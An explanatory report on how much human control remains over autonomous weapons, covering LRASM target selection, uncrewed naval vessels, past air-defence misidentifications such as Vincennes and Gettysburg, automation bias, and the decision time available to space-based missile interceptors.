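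People choose which ship the American Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) will attack, but the missile determines which of the objects it detects is that ship. The people who launch it set a point for it to fly to and supply information about the target. The missile reaches that point by satellite navigation and then uses its own sensors to locate and identify the ship, according to *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1*, an assessment by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. Naval News' *BAE Systems continues advanced seeker production for LRASM* (2020) adds that the missile is designed to destroy specific targets within a group of ships. Once the missile has identified its target, an infrared seeker selects the place on the hull to hit.

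The Navy describes the guidance as "semi-autonomous" in NAVAIR's *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*, and says that it can work from "less-precise target cueing data". Whether "semi-autonomous" is accurate depends on how specifically people chose the target. If planners select one destroyer that a patrol aircraft saw 20 minutes ago, the missile only has to find it. Planners could presumably also give the same missile an area and the signature of a class of warship, in which case it would select the target itself and be autonomous under the Pentagon's own definition.

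Accounts of a 2013 missile test differ. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, reported that the missile switched to autonomous guidance about halfway through its flight, then detected and hit an uncrewed 260-foot ship. Markoff (2014) wrote in *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill* that the missile cut its link to its operators and "decided which of three ships to attack". Both accounts can be true if the planners had programmed the missile to look for a particular one of the three.

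The longer the flight, the more the missile has to work out for itself. Take a ship that can move at 30 knots in any direction, and a missile that flies at 270 metres a second (an assumed speed) with no updates on the way:

| Distance to target | Flight time | How far the ship can move | Area it could be in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 miles | 20 minutes | 18 km | about 1,060 sq km |
| 1,000 miles | 99 minutes | 92 km | about 26,600 sq km |

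Five times the range means 25 times the area, with more merchant ships in it. This matters because the newest version of LRASM, the C-3, has a range of about 1,000 miles, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy asks Lockheed Martin for artificial intelligence (AI) to double the range* (2025). The C-3 also adds a beyond-the-horizon communication link that could carry newer information or an order to stop. But the Navy wanted LRASM partly to depend less on such links, and an enemy will try to jam them.

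Suppose a tanker is sailing four kilometres from the missile's target, a destroyer. If the sensors work as intended, the missile compares the two ships and does not attack the tanker. The Defense Post writes that LRASM can distinguish warships from decoys and non-combatant vessels, but cites no test. By late 2024 the Pentagon's testers had seen it hit targets only in "benign" conditions and lacked the data to judge how effective it would be in combat. The tanker is in more danger if the destroyer has left or has hidden behind it. The Navy has not said publicly whether a missile that finds no match ditches in the sea, keeps searching or attacks the ship that comes closest to matching. The 1907 convention has a rule for torpedoes that miss, but not for missiles, which did not yet exist.

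### Boats that take the gun but not the crew

A missile can attack only once, but an uncrewed vessel can patrol for months and might have to decide many times whether to fire. The US Navy went from four small uncrewed surface vessels to hundreds during 2025 and planned three new divisions of them, according to Fletcher's *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year* (2026). The Navy also intends to buy vessels that carry their equipment, including weapons, in containers. In autumn 2026 the 42-metre Seahawk became the first large uncrewed vessel to deploy with an aircraft carrier and its escorts, sailing with the Theodore Roosevelt. The acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, said, "Imagine having more guns out there," according to The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first*.

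Cao's remark does not establish that Seahawk has guns. The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* reports that the vessel was unarmed on delivery in 2021 and that the Navy has not disclosed its current equipment. The intention to arm such vessels is clearer. Another, Ranger, test-fired a large air-defence missile in 2021, and the Navy wants 36 medium-sized vessels by the end of fiscal year 2027, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities*.

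Ukraine has the most combat experience with drone boats, and people have steered most of its attacks. Operators watch video over a satellite link and drive a boat loaded with explosives into a Russian ship, or fire missiles from it at aircraft. This lets a person approve each attack, but only while the link lasts. CSIS calls the link a "tether" and the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems, because most of them become useless when an enemy cuts it.

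Seahawk can switch to other communication paths if the main one fails. That helps against jamming but not against the loss of the ship that controls it. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* addresses this problem. An enemy who sinks or jams the controlling ship disarms all its uncrewed vessels at once if every shot needs approval. Vessels allowed to fight on without approval would stay armed with nobody in charge. The Center for Public Integrity, reporting on an earlier American drone-boat project called Sea Mob, said commanders would be most tempted to let machines decide if communication links failed.

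A trial that BAE Systems, a British arms company, made public in November 2026 suggests that requiring human approval need not make a weapon less accurate. The company fitted its control software to a 14-metre fast boat with a remotely operated gun. According to Naval Today, a person identified the target as a threat and authorised the attack, and the system then aimed and fired from about a kilometre away. A former Royal Marine who worked the gun by hand had to approach to about 500 metres to score comparable hits. Machines aim well from a bouncing boat, but that does not settle who should choose the target.

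These are the company's own results, against a simulated threat. The operator had time to identify the threat, but no jamming of the link was reported. A boat at 60 knots covers a kilometre in 32 seconds, so even an attack at full speed may leave time for one approval, though perhaps not for ten.

### Why orders may not reach a submerged vehicle

BAE uses the same software in Herne, an underwater vehicle, where human approval is much harder to arrange. Seawater conducts electricity, so a radio wave drives currents in it and loses its energy to them. Engineers measure the loss by the skin depth, δ, the distance over which the signal's strength falls to 37 per cent. For ordinary seawater:

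δ ≈ 252 / √f

Here δ is in metres and f is the frequency in hertz. Ten skin depths is a reasonable rough limit for a sensitive receiver, because only about two billionths of the signal's power remains at that depth.

| Radio signal | Skin depth | Ten skin depths | What it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary marine radio, 156 MHz | 2 cm | 20 cm | Speech |
| Very low frequency, 20 kHz | 1.8 m | 18 m | A few hundred bits a second at most |
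| Extremely low frequency, 76 Hz | 29 m | 290 m | A few letters in several minutes |

The radio frequencies that penetrate water carry very little data, because a signal cannot vary much faster than the wave that carries it. They also work only from land to vehicle, because the transmitters need antennas hundreds of metres or even kilometres long, which no small vehicle can carry. A commander might be able to send the vehicle a short order to stop, but the vehicle could not send back a request for approval or a picture of what it had found.

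Sound travels much further through water than radio does, but only at about 1,500 metres a second. Over ten kilometres, a message and its reply take at least 13 seconds. At 5,000 bits a second, a good rate over several kilometres, a one-megabyte sonar image takes 27 minutes to send, while a hundred-character message takes a fraction of a second. An operator could therefore receive "hostile submarine, 90 per cent" in time to approve an attack, but not the evidence for it. Approving the attack would then mean accepting the machine's label. The sound may also reveal the vehicle's position.

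A submarine can control a heavy torpedo through a wire that unreels behind it, but an uncrewed underwater vehicle on a patrol of several weeks cannot trail one. The vehicle can come up and raise an antenna, but this takes time and makes it easier to detect. If it stays deep, its operators may be unable to approve or veto an attack, leaving only limits set in advance, as with the CAPTOR mine.

Underwater vehicles are useful even if they aren't allowed to attack on their own. Cao said the United States could not have cleared mines from the contested waters of Hormuz without underwater drones. Clearing mines from the seabed is also less dangerous than attacking submarines, because a mistake wastes an explosive charge rather than possibly killing a whole crew.

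### Self-defence with nobody aboard

Gary Roughead, the US Navy's chief of naval operations from 2007 to 2011, argues that humans should make the decision to fire except in immediate self-defence. That exception is easy to defend on a crewed ship, where waiting could kill people, but on an uncrewed ship the worst result of waiting for a human decision is losing the vessel and its equipment.

The best argument for keeping the exception is that the vessel may be protecting other people. An uncrewed escort with radar and missiles is part of a carrier's defences, and losing it leaves the sailors it protects more exposed. But that is defence of others, and it depends on where the vessel is, so the argument does not cover a vessel patrolling alone. An escort also has a crewed ship nearby, often close enough for someone aboard to approve the shot or at least to switch the automatic mode on and off.

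The threat to an uncrewed vessel may also be capture. In August 2022 an Iranian Revolutionary Guard ship towed an unarmed American drone boat in the Gulf, and released it after a US patrol ship and a helicopter arrived. An armed boat with a broad self-defence rule might have fired at the sailors handling the towline, killing people to protect a replaceable machine and perhaps starting a larger fight. It could instead have wiped its memory or flooded its hull.

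A narrower exception would let an uncrewed vessel shoot automatically at an incoming missile or torpedo, but not at the boat, aircraft or submarine that launched it. This would still serve most of the purpose of Roughead's exception. The Pentagon's exemption from senior review is similar, but it requires an operator who can step in, a condition that a vehicle at depth usually cannot meet. If such a vehicle fired back at the source of a torpedo, it would be attacking a crew based on sound alone, and nobody could stop the attack.

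## When machines and crews misjudge a target

Nine well-known cases make up most of the public record of air defences misjudging a target. In seven, a ship or a land-based Patriot battery shot at something friendly or civilian. In the other two, a ship failed to shoot at a real missile.

| Case | What happened | Who or what decided | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Stark, 1987 | Two Iraqi missiles hit the ship | Crew did not fire | 37 |
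| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Ship shot down an Iranian airliner | Captain | 290 |
| USS Jarrett, 1991 | Phalanx gun hit USS Missouri | Gun in automatic mode | 0 |
| Yugiri, 1996 | Ship shot down a US A-6 | Gunnery officer | 0 |
| Patriot, March 2003 | Battery shot down a British Tornado | Crew, relying on the computer's classification | 2 |
| Patriot, April 2003 | Battery shot down a US F/A-18 | System in automatic mode | 1 |
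| INS Hanit, 2006 | Hezbollah missile hit the ship | Defences not set to fire | 4 |
| Hessen, 2024 | Ship fired at a US drone and missed | Crew | 0 |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Ship shot down a US F/A-18 | Captain | 0 |

### USS Vincennes: good data, misread

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with the Iranian military. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its data on tape, so the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) could compare those data with what the crew reported:

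| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder code | 6760, in a mode that all aircraft use | 1100, in a mode the crew linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, above 12,000 feet at the decision to fire | Descending, with several people recalling about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Path | Inside the airway, 3.4 nautical miles from its centre | Veering into an attack position |

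The first mistake was built into standing instructions, which required ships to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". An operator applied that label as the aircraft left the coast. A second operator then checked its transponder, selecting the track while it was over the airport and leaving it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on the screen moved with the airliner, but the equipment was still set to receive replies from Bandar Abbas. The operator reported an F-14 after receiving a code that probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there, since atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day.

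The report spread over the ship's intercom, and somebody tagged the track as an F-14 on the large screens. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge this, but the label stayed. He was also directing the gun battle. One of his guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment off the desks. He had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

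Rogers had said he would engage at 20 nautical miles, but he held off when the aircraft reached that distance. It did not answer the ship's radio warnings. In the last half minute, a petty officer repeatedly reported that it was descending. The large screens could not display altitude, and Rogers's air-defence adviser did not check it on the console in front of him. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," the adviser testified. Rogers turned the firing key, and two missiles hit the airliner 38 seconds later. Navy doctors who studied the crew's testimony suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort the evidence to fit that expectation.

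Another explanation is that the crew confused two aircraft because a track number was reused. Aegis first labelled the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131, the number a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was using for it. About three minutes later, data from a British warship attached 4474 to a friendly jet over the Gulf of Oman. According to Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The inquiry's timeline partly supports this account, because it shows that an operator called up 4474 for five seconds while the jet was flying at 448 knots. But the inquiry concluded that track numbers had not been mixed up on the data link, and it traced one operator's memory of 7,800 feet to the airliner's altitude as it fell. If the track-number explanation is right, the error was partly due to software that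 reused a number without warning anybody.

The officers who reviewed the evidence disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. General George Crist, the regional commander, wrote that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought Rogers would have faced much the same decision anyway, because an unidentified aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading for the ship and was ignoring warnings.

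The captain of Sides judged the same aircraft harmless because to him it "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft", according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*. This gives Fogarty's view some support, although the captain had an easier judgement to make, since Sides was not in the gunfight and the airliner was crossing the ship's path.

Supporters of automation cite Vincennes because the ship's computer had correct data and people misread it. Work attributes the disaster to the overload on the ship's commanders and argues that better automation for combining and processing data might have prevented it. That is a good argument for better displays, such as the one Crowe requested to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, but a weaker one for automatic fire. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft.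 A person labeled the airliner hostile; the ship's automatic rule for labeling tracks as assumed enemies applied only above 1,150 knots, three times the airliner's speed. If Rogers had activated a rule to fire at any assumed enemy within ten miles, the computer would have shot down the airliner even though all its measurements were correct.

### When the machine picks the wrong object

The clearest error by an automatic naval weapon happened on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War. Iraq had fired at a group of ships including the battleship USS Missouri, which launched chaff, clouds of metal-coated strips that give a missile's radar a false target. The Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit Missouri, two or three miles away, but injured nobody, according to a later Pentagon report on depleted uranium in the Gulf. Missouri was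 well beyond the gun's effective range but within reach of its shells.

There is poor evidence that the Yugiri accident was a failure of autonomy, although it is often cited as one alongside Jarrett. In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer shot down an American A-6 that was towing a practice target. Its radar had locked on to the aircraft instead of the target. Both aviators ejected and survived. The National Security Journal article presents the accident as a warning about fully automated weapons, but it also reports that a review board found that the Phalanx had been under manual control. The gunnery officer had ordered it to fire before the A-6 was clear.

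Patriot made deadlier mistakes during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March its computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen. The British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad, and that the Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had probably failed. The crew had trained more on recognising generic threats than on spotting false alarms.

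On 2 April, Patriot radars showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. In Scharre's account, headquarters told a battery to ready its launchers as a precaution, but did not order it to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, and killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. People had decided to ready the launchers, but they had not realised that doing so in automatic mode would lead the battery to fire.

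### When a friend doesn't answer

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the Houthis fired drones and cruise missiles at the American carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. Later that night one of the escorts, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The first missile destroyed one jet after its crew had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other. The cruiser's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. The sailors in its combat centre "believed them to be enemy anti-ship cruise missiles", according to the Navy report quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

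Almost every means of recognising the jets was impaired at the same time. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's friend-or-foe system had been failing on and off, and that the sailors on watch did not know it was out of order. The data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft was also unreliable. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and the radar aircraft overhead had problems with its own radar. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, so they would naturally have suspected any aircraft still flying.

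Gettysburg may have had an automatic safeguard against this accident. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a Station HYPO blog post, says the ship queries every target before launch and cannot fire at one that gives the coded friendly reply. If so, the safeguard relied on the equipment that was failing, and it could not distinguish a friendly jet whose reply did not get through from a missile, which sends no reply.

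Task & Purpose reports that the investigators found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". In the Navy's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command blamed too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" for the captain and poor cohesion in the group. The summary does not mention the equipment, but Navy officials told reporters that the identification problem affected ships across the fleet and that the service had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident.

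Press coverage in 1988 was similarly one-sided. Time's *Blaming men not machines* reported, based on leaked findings, that the Vincennes crew had been blamed, although Fogarty also recommended changes to the displays and the transponder equipment. In both accidents people made the fatal decision, but their equipment made the mistake easier.

The crew of the German frigate Hessen made a similar error in February 2024, when they fired two missiles at a drone over the Red Sea. The drone gave no friendly signal, and none of the allies they asked had claimed it. It was an American Reaper, and it survived only because both missiles malfunctioned. The crews of Vincennes, Hessen and Gettysburg all treated the lack of a reply as evidence of an enemy, but this is weak evidence when the equipment is faulty or when a civilian pilot may be listening to another frequency.

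### Ships that held their fire

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The crew had known about the aircraft for some time but did not expect an attack, because Iraq was not fighting the United States. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby, so it had no chance of stopping the missiles. Automatic mode might not have saved Stark either, because the gun sits at the stern of that class of ship and the superstructure blocks part of its view forward.

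A Hezbollah missile hit the Israeli corvette INS Hanit off Beirut in July 2006 and killed four sailors. The ship carried a Phalanx gun and interceptor missiles, but they were not set to fire. Israel's navy had not expected Hezbollah to have an anti-ship missile of that kind.

*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) argues that policymakers who insist on human judgement wrongly assume there will be time for it. The paper opens with a fictional attack in which supersonic missiles sink an American destroyer because its crew has set Aegis to wait for permission. The closest real cases are Stark and Hanit, and both support the point that a defence is useless when switched off. But the main mistake in each case was judging, well before launch, that an attack was unlikely, so neither case shows that people reacted too slowly.

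After the attack on Stark, the Pentagon revised the rules for ships in the Gulf and stressed that captains need not wait for an enemy to shoot first. Less than 14 months later, Vincennes fired on Flight 655, and Fogarty listed that attack on Stark among the reasons for Rogers's decision. A captain who is readier to fire is less likely to let a real attack through but more likely to fire on a harmless target.

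### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose a classifier sorts 100,000 tracks, of which 1 in 1,000 is hostile. It catches 99 per cent of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones:

| | Flagged as hostile | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 flagged tracks are hostile, or 9 per cent. The classifier is rarely wrong about any one harmless track, but there are so many of them that its few mistakes outnumber the real attackers. In general, if p is the share of tracks that are hostile, s the share of hostile tracks caught and f the share of harmless tracks wrongly flagged:

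share of flagged tracks that are hostile = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Over the Gulf in 1988, the true share of hostile tracks was probably lower than 1 in 1,000. The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry counted more than 1,000 commercial flights a week there, and the last confirmed attack on shipping by Iran's air force had been five months earlier. If 1 track in 20,000 were hostile, only about half a per cent of the tracks the classifier flagged would be hostile. During a raid, when perhaps half of all tracks are hostile, the figure would be about 99 per cent. That is a good reason to use automatic modes only in a raid, provided somebody notices when the raid has ended; Gettysburg fired while its own side's aircraft were returning.

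With stricter criteria, the classifier raises fewer false alarms but misses more missiles. If it flags only 0.1 per cent of harmless tracks and 90 per cent of hostile ones, 47 per cent of its alarms are real, but it misses one missile in ten, which is too many for a captain to accept.

A second check is much more useful if it is independent of the first. When an independent and equally accurate test examines the flagged tracks, about 91 per cent of those it also flags are hostile. On the Vincennes, the later reports were not independent, because most of the crew were repeating or building on one operator's announcement of an F-14. Agreement among five people therefore added little to the original report.

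These figures assume that the classifier mistakes 1 per cent of harmless tracks for hostile ones. A rule limited to fast, low, inbound objects should make far fewer of these errors, because so few harmless objects fit that description.

### Whether a supervisor catches the error

A person watching the system could independently check it, but experiments suggest that people who work with an automated aid often accept its output without adequate checking, a tendency called automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task with accurate gauges. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce a problem, the students who had it noticed the problem 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those with gauges alone. When the aid recommended something that the gauges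 contradicted, the students who had it followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time.

Training does not remove automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested airline pilots in a simulator with a false engine-fire warning that no other instrument supported. Every pilot who received the warning shut the engine down. About two thirds later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared, much as sailors on Vincennes remembered a descent that their screens had not shown.

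Attention also fades. In Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people who watched a pointer for two hours for occasional double jumps missed about 16 per cent of them in the first half hour and 26 per cent in the second. In a flight simulator study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people who had other tasks caught only about a third of the failures of an automated aid whose reliability stayed constant, but people whose only task was to monitor it caught nearly all of them. A navy could therefore assign one sailor solely to watch the automatic mode, in short shifts.

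*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) describes the largest test of automation bias in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after advice from a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Shallow training could therefore make a supervisor more prone to this bias. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, without radar, a crew or an incoming missile.

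In a later study with higher imagined stakes, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) showed people brief images and asked them to tell enemies from civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, so its advice contained no information. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their judgement in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. Some deference made sense because the images were deliberately hard to read.

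The March 2003 Patriot shootdown fits this research well. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operators had learned to trust its software. The Vincennes case fits badly because the computer showed a climbing aircraft with an ordinary transponder code, and the crew believed each other instead, though Singer presents them as unwilling to challenge the computer. Sides seems a better example of deference to a machine. According to Moore County Airport, its captain kept his correct assessment to himself because he assumed that Vincennes, with its Aegis radar, had better information.

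The Gettysburg incident shows that a veto can do little once firing has started. The two launches were about a minute apart. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the officer running the strike group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times. The War Zone adds that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to stop. Everyone in the group had the authority to intervene, but they were still working out what had happened, which takes longer than a missile's flight.

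### What nobody has counted

In the seven mistaken shootings, shots that a person approved killed 292 people and shots in automatic mode killed one. These totals are very weak evidence that automatic modes are safer, because navies do not publish how often each mode has fired, or how many friendly aircraft an active rule has correctly left alone. Captains also tend to reserve automatic modes for emergencies, when fewer civilians may be nearby.

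Patriot's record in the 2003 Iraq war is the nearest thing to a proper count of such errors. The Defense Science Board reported that the system engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and destroyed eight for certain and probably the ninth. It also shot down two allied aircraft. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down only one friendly aircraft for every 20,500, but friendly aircraft made up two of its 11 targets, or 18 per cent. The board pointed out that, with some 60 Patriot units watching so many flights, even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen.

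Nothing comparable exists for ships, although the Houthis had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times by late 2024 and more than 30 American surface warships took part in the fighting. Even accounts of known accidents can be wrong at first. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe initially told the public that Flight 655 was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its air corridor, and Fogarty's report contradicted him on all three points. Fogarty was able to contradict these claims because he had the ship's tapes.

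The accident record can show how these systems fail, but not how often, or whether a person or a machine would make fewer mistakes against the same targets. The Vincennes tapes recorded tracks, active rules and most button presses, so the US Navy probably has much of the data needed to answer both questions. It has good reason to keep the rules secret, since an enemy who knew them could design a missile's flight to avoid triggering them. Publishing only the totals of correct and mistaken shots in each mode would reveal much less.

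## Interceptors and armed satellites in space

Nobody has shot down a missile from orbit, so space-based interceptors have no accident record like the one from ships. But physicists can calculate their timing, and it leaves a person very little time to decide. That time is shortest when the target is an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in its boost phase, while its engines burn.

A rocket is bright and still in one piece while its engines burn. Once they stop, it can release warheads and decoys that look alike to sensors in the vacuum of space. According to Defense One (2026), interceptors aimed at the midcourse phase that follows would have perhaps 15 minutes to reach their targets, compared with less than three while the engines burn. That would give a person time to approve a shot, but the interceptors would have to cope with the decoys.

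### From ignition to impact

Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher (2004), in *Boost-Phase Defense Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles*, described how an interception would work. For a solid-fuel missile, with timings from the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), the steps are:

1. Detect. About 30 seconds after ignition, the rocket climbs above any thick cloud, at roughly 7 kilometres, and a satellite's infrared sensor picks up the hot exhaust.
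2. Confirm. Jet aircraft and large fires also show up as bright spots, so software checks whether this one is moving sideways at high speed.
3. Estimate the trajectory. By about 45 seconds, successive positions give a rough heading, which is enough to aim an interceptor.
4. Authorise. A person approves the shot, or a rule set in advance allows it.
5. Burn. The interceptor leaves the satellite that has supplied its power and communications. At about 10 g, it takes some 40 seconds to reach 4 kilometres a second.
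6. Hit. A steerable "kill vehicle" finds the rocket's body beside the much brighter exhaust and rams it at 10 kilometres a second or more. It carries no explosive, because at that speed the collision releases as much energy as ten times the vehicle's mass in TNT.

A liquid-fuel missile climbs more slowly, so the earliest moment to fire is about 65 seconds after ignition, but its engines also burn longer.

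An interceptor that hits a missile while its engines are burning stops the engines but usually leaves the warhead intact, so the warhead falls short of its target. If North Korea had fired the missile at the United States, a live nuclear warhead could land in China, Russia, Canada or a nearer part of the United States, depending partly on when the interceptor hits.

### The price of thirty seconds

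How far away an interceptor can be when the missile takes off depends on the time left for its flight:

reach = interceptor speed × (burn time − time to detect and track − time to decide)

Suppose the missile burns for 180 seconds, detection and tracking take 50 seconds, and the interceptor averages 4 kilometres a second. If it launches without waiting for a human decision, it has 130 seconds to fly and can reach 520 kilometres. If an officer gets 30 seconds to decide, it has 100 seconds and can reach 400 kilometres. The area an interceptor covers grows with the square of its reach, so allowing those 30 seconds requires (520/400)² = 1.69 times as many interceptors.

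For a rough idea of the totals, spread the interceptors evenly over the band between 45 degrees north and 45 degrees south, which covers about 361 million square kilometres:

| Time to decide | Reach | Interceptors needed to have one in range on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 520 km | 425 |
| 15 seconds | 460 km | 540 |
| 30 seconds | 400 km | 720 |
| 60 seconds | 280 km | 1,460 |

This simplified model assumes one missile, interceptors that never fail, and a hit at the last moment of the burn. It also assumes the same average speed for every flight, although an interceptor spends a larger share of a shorter flight accelerating. If the interceptor needs 40 seconds to reach 4 kilometres a second, it loses about 80 kilometres of reach in every row, and the 30-second pause then raises the number of interceptors needed by 90 per cent instead of 69.

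The American Physical Society study used a fuller model and required at least one interceptor to be in range of every missile at all times. It took two North Korean missiles as its examples, the liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 and the solid-fuel Hwasong-18:

| Attack | No time to decide | 30 seconds to decide | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 | 25% |
| Four Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 | 38% |
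| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 | 38% |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 | 125% |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 | 125% |

The increases differ because interceptors have more time to reach one missile than the other. An interceptor has about 220 seconds to reach the Hwasong-15 and 120 seconds to reach the Hwasong-18, so a 30-second pause uses up a seventh of the available time in the first case and a quarter in the second. The simple model's figure of 69 per cent falls between the two increases. All the study's figures leave out Alaska and the northernmost cities of the other states, because defending them would require earlier hits and many more interceptors.

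Not all of those 30 seconds would be for human deliberation. The "no time to decide" column also leaves no time to check whether the launch is a spoof. Frederick Lamb, who chaired the study, said in a later talk that a defence would usually need at least 30 seconds beyond the earliest firing time to determine whether the rocket is an ICBM on an attack trajectory (Lamb (2026), in *The "Golden Dome"*). Software would need that evidence too, so removing the person would save little time unless the software fired at a rocket it had not identified.

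The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for the US Congress, estimated that 7,800 interceptor satellites, enough to engage ten ICBMs launched almost together, would cost about $720 billion over 20 years (*CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*). In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) infer from their own model that the CBO allowed only about 15 seconds between the missile's launch and the interceptor's, which leaves "functionally no decision time". On the simple model, allowing another 30 seconds would require about 49 per cent more satellites if the missile burns for 180 seconds. At the CBO's $22 million each, the first set of extra satellites would cost roughly $85 billion and last only five years.

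An adversary can also shorten the time available for a decision by building missiles that burn out faster. Stein and colleagues modelled a possible missile that burns for 100 seconds. If detection and tracking took 50 seconds and a decision took 30, an interceptor would have 20 seconds to fly and could reach 80 kilometres. No affordable number of satellites would then leave time for a human decision, and even an interceptor fired automatically would reach only 200 kilometres.

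One proposal would gain time by launching interceptors before the threat's trajectory is clear. Priedhorsky and Wells (2026), in *Space-Based Missile Defense with Early Interceptor Launch Strategies*, simulated interceptors with adjustable engines that launch as soon as the system identifies a threat and correct their course on the way. They left reliable early detection, the hard part, for later work. An officer would presumably have a minute or more after launch to order the interceptor to miss, and waiting for that decision would not reduce its reach. But every false alarm would use up an interceptor and leave a gap in the constellation, and a veto would work only if the order reached the interceptor.

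### From Brilliant Pebbles to Golden Dome

The US Air Force studied orbital interceptors as early as 1961. The idea became famous with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme that President Reagan announced in 1983, and its most developed version was Brilliant Pebbles. Each "pebble" was to be a small interceptor in a protective satellite with its own sensor, so it would not need other satellites to find its target. Once people on the ground had enabled the constellation, the pebbles were to find and attack missiles largely by themselves, within limits set in advance, as described for ships.

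The first phase of Brilliant Pebbles called for 4,600 interceptors, but the government cancelled the programme in 1993. A later experimental satellite, NFIRE, was originally meant to fire a small projectile at a warhead. Critics called this a stepping stone to space-based interceptors, and NFIRE launched in 2007 with only sensors. The cost of reaching orbit has since fallen. SpaceX's Starlink network now has more than 10,000 satellites, according to Stein and colleagues, which is over twice the number planned for the first phase of Brilliant Pebbles.

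President Trump ordered a new attempt in January 2025. The programme, now called Golden Dome, is meant to join existing ground and sea defences to new sensors and, eventually, interceptors in orbit. Twelve companies, including SpaceX, Lockheed Martin and Anduril, hold prototype agreements worth up to $3.2 billion. They have to pass four "gates", or tests, as General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, explained in August 2026:

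- Gate 1: finish a design and test its components.
- Gate 2: build something that can go into space.
- Gate 3: show that it works there.
- Gate 4: show that it works with the rest of Golden Dome.

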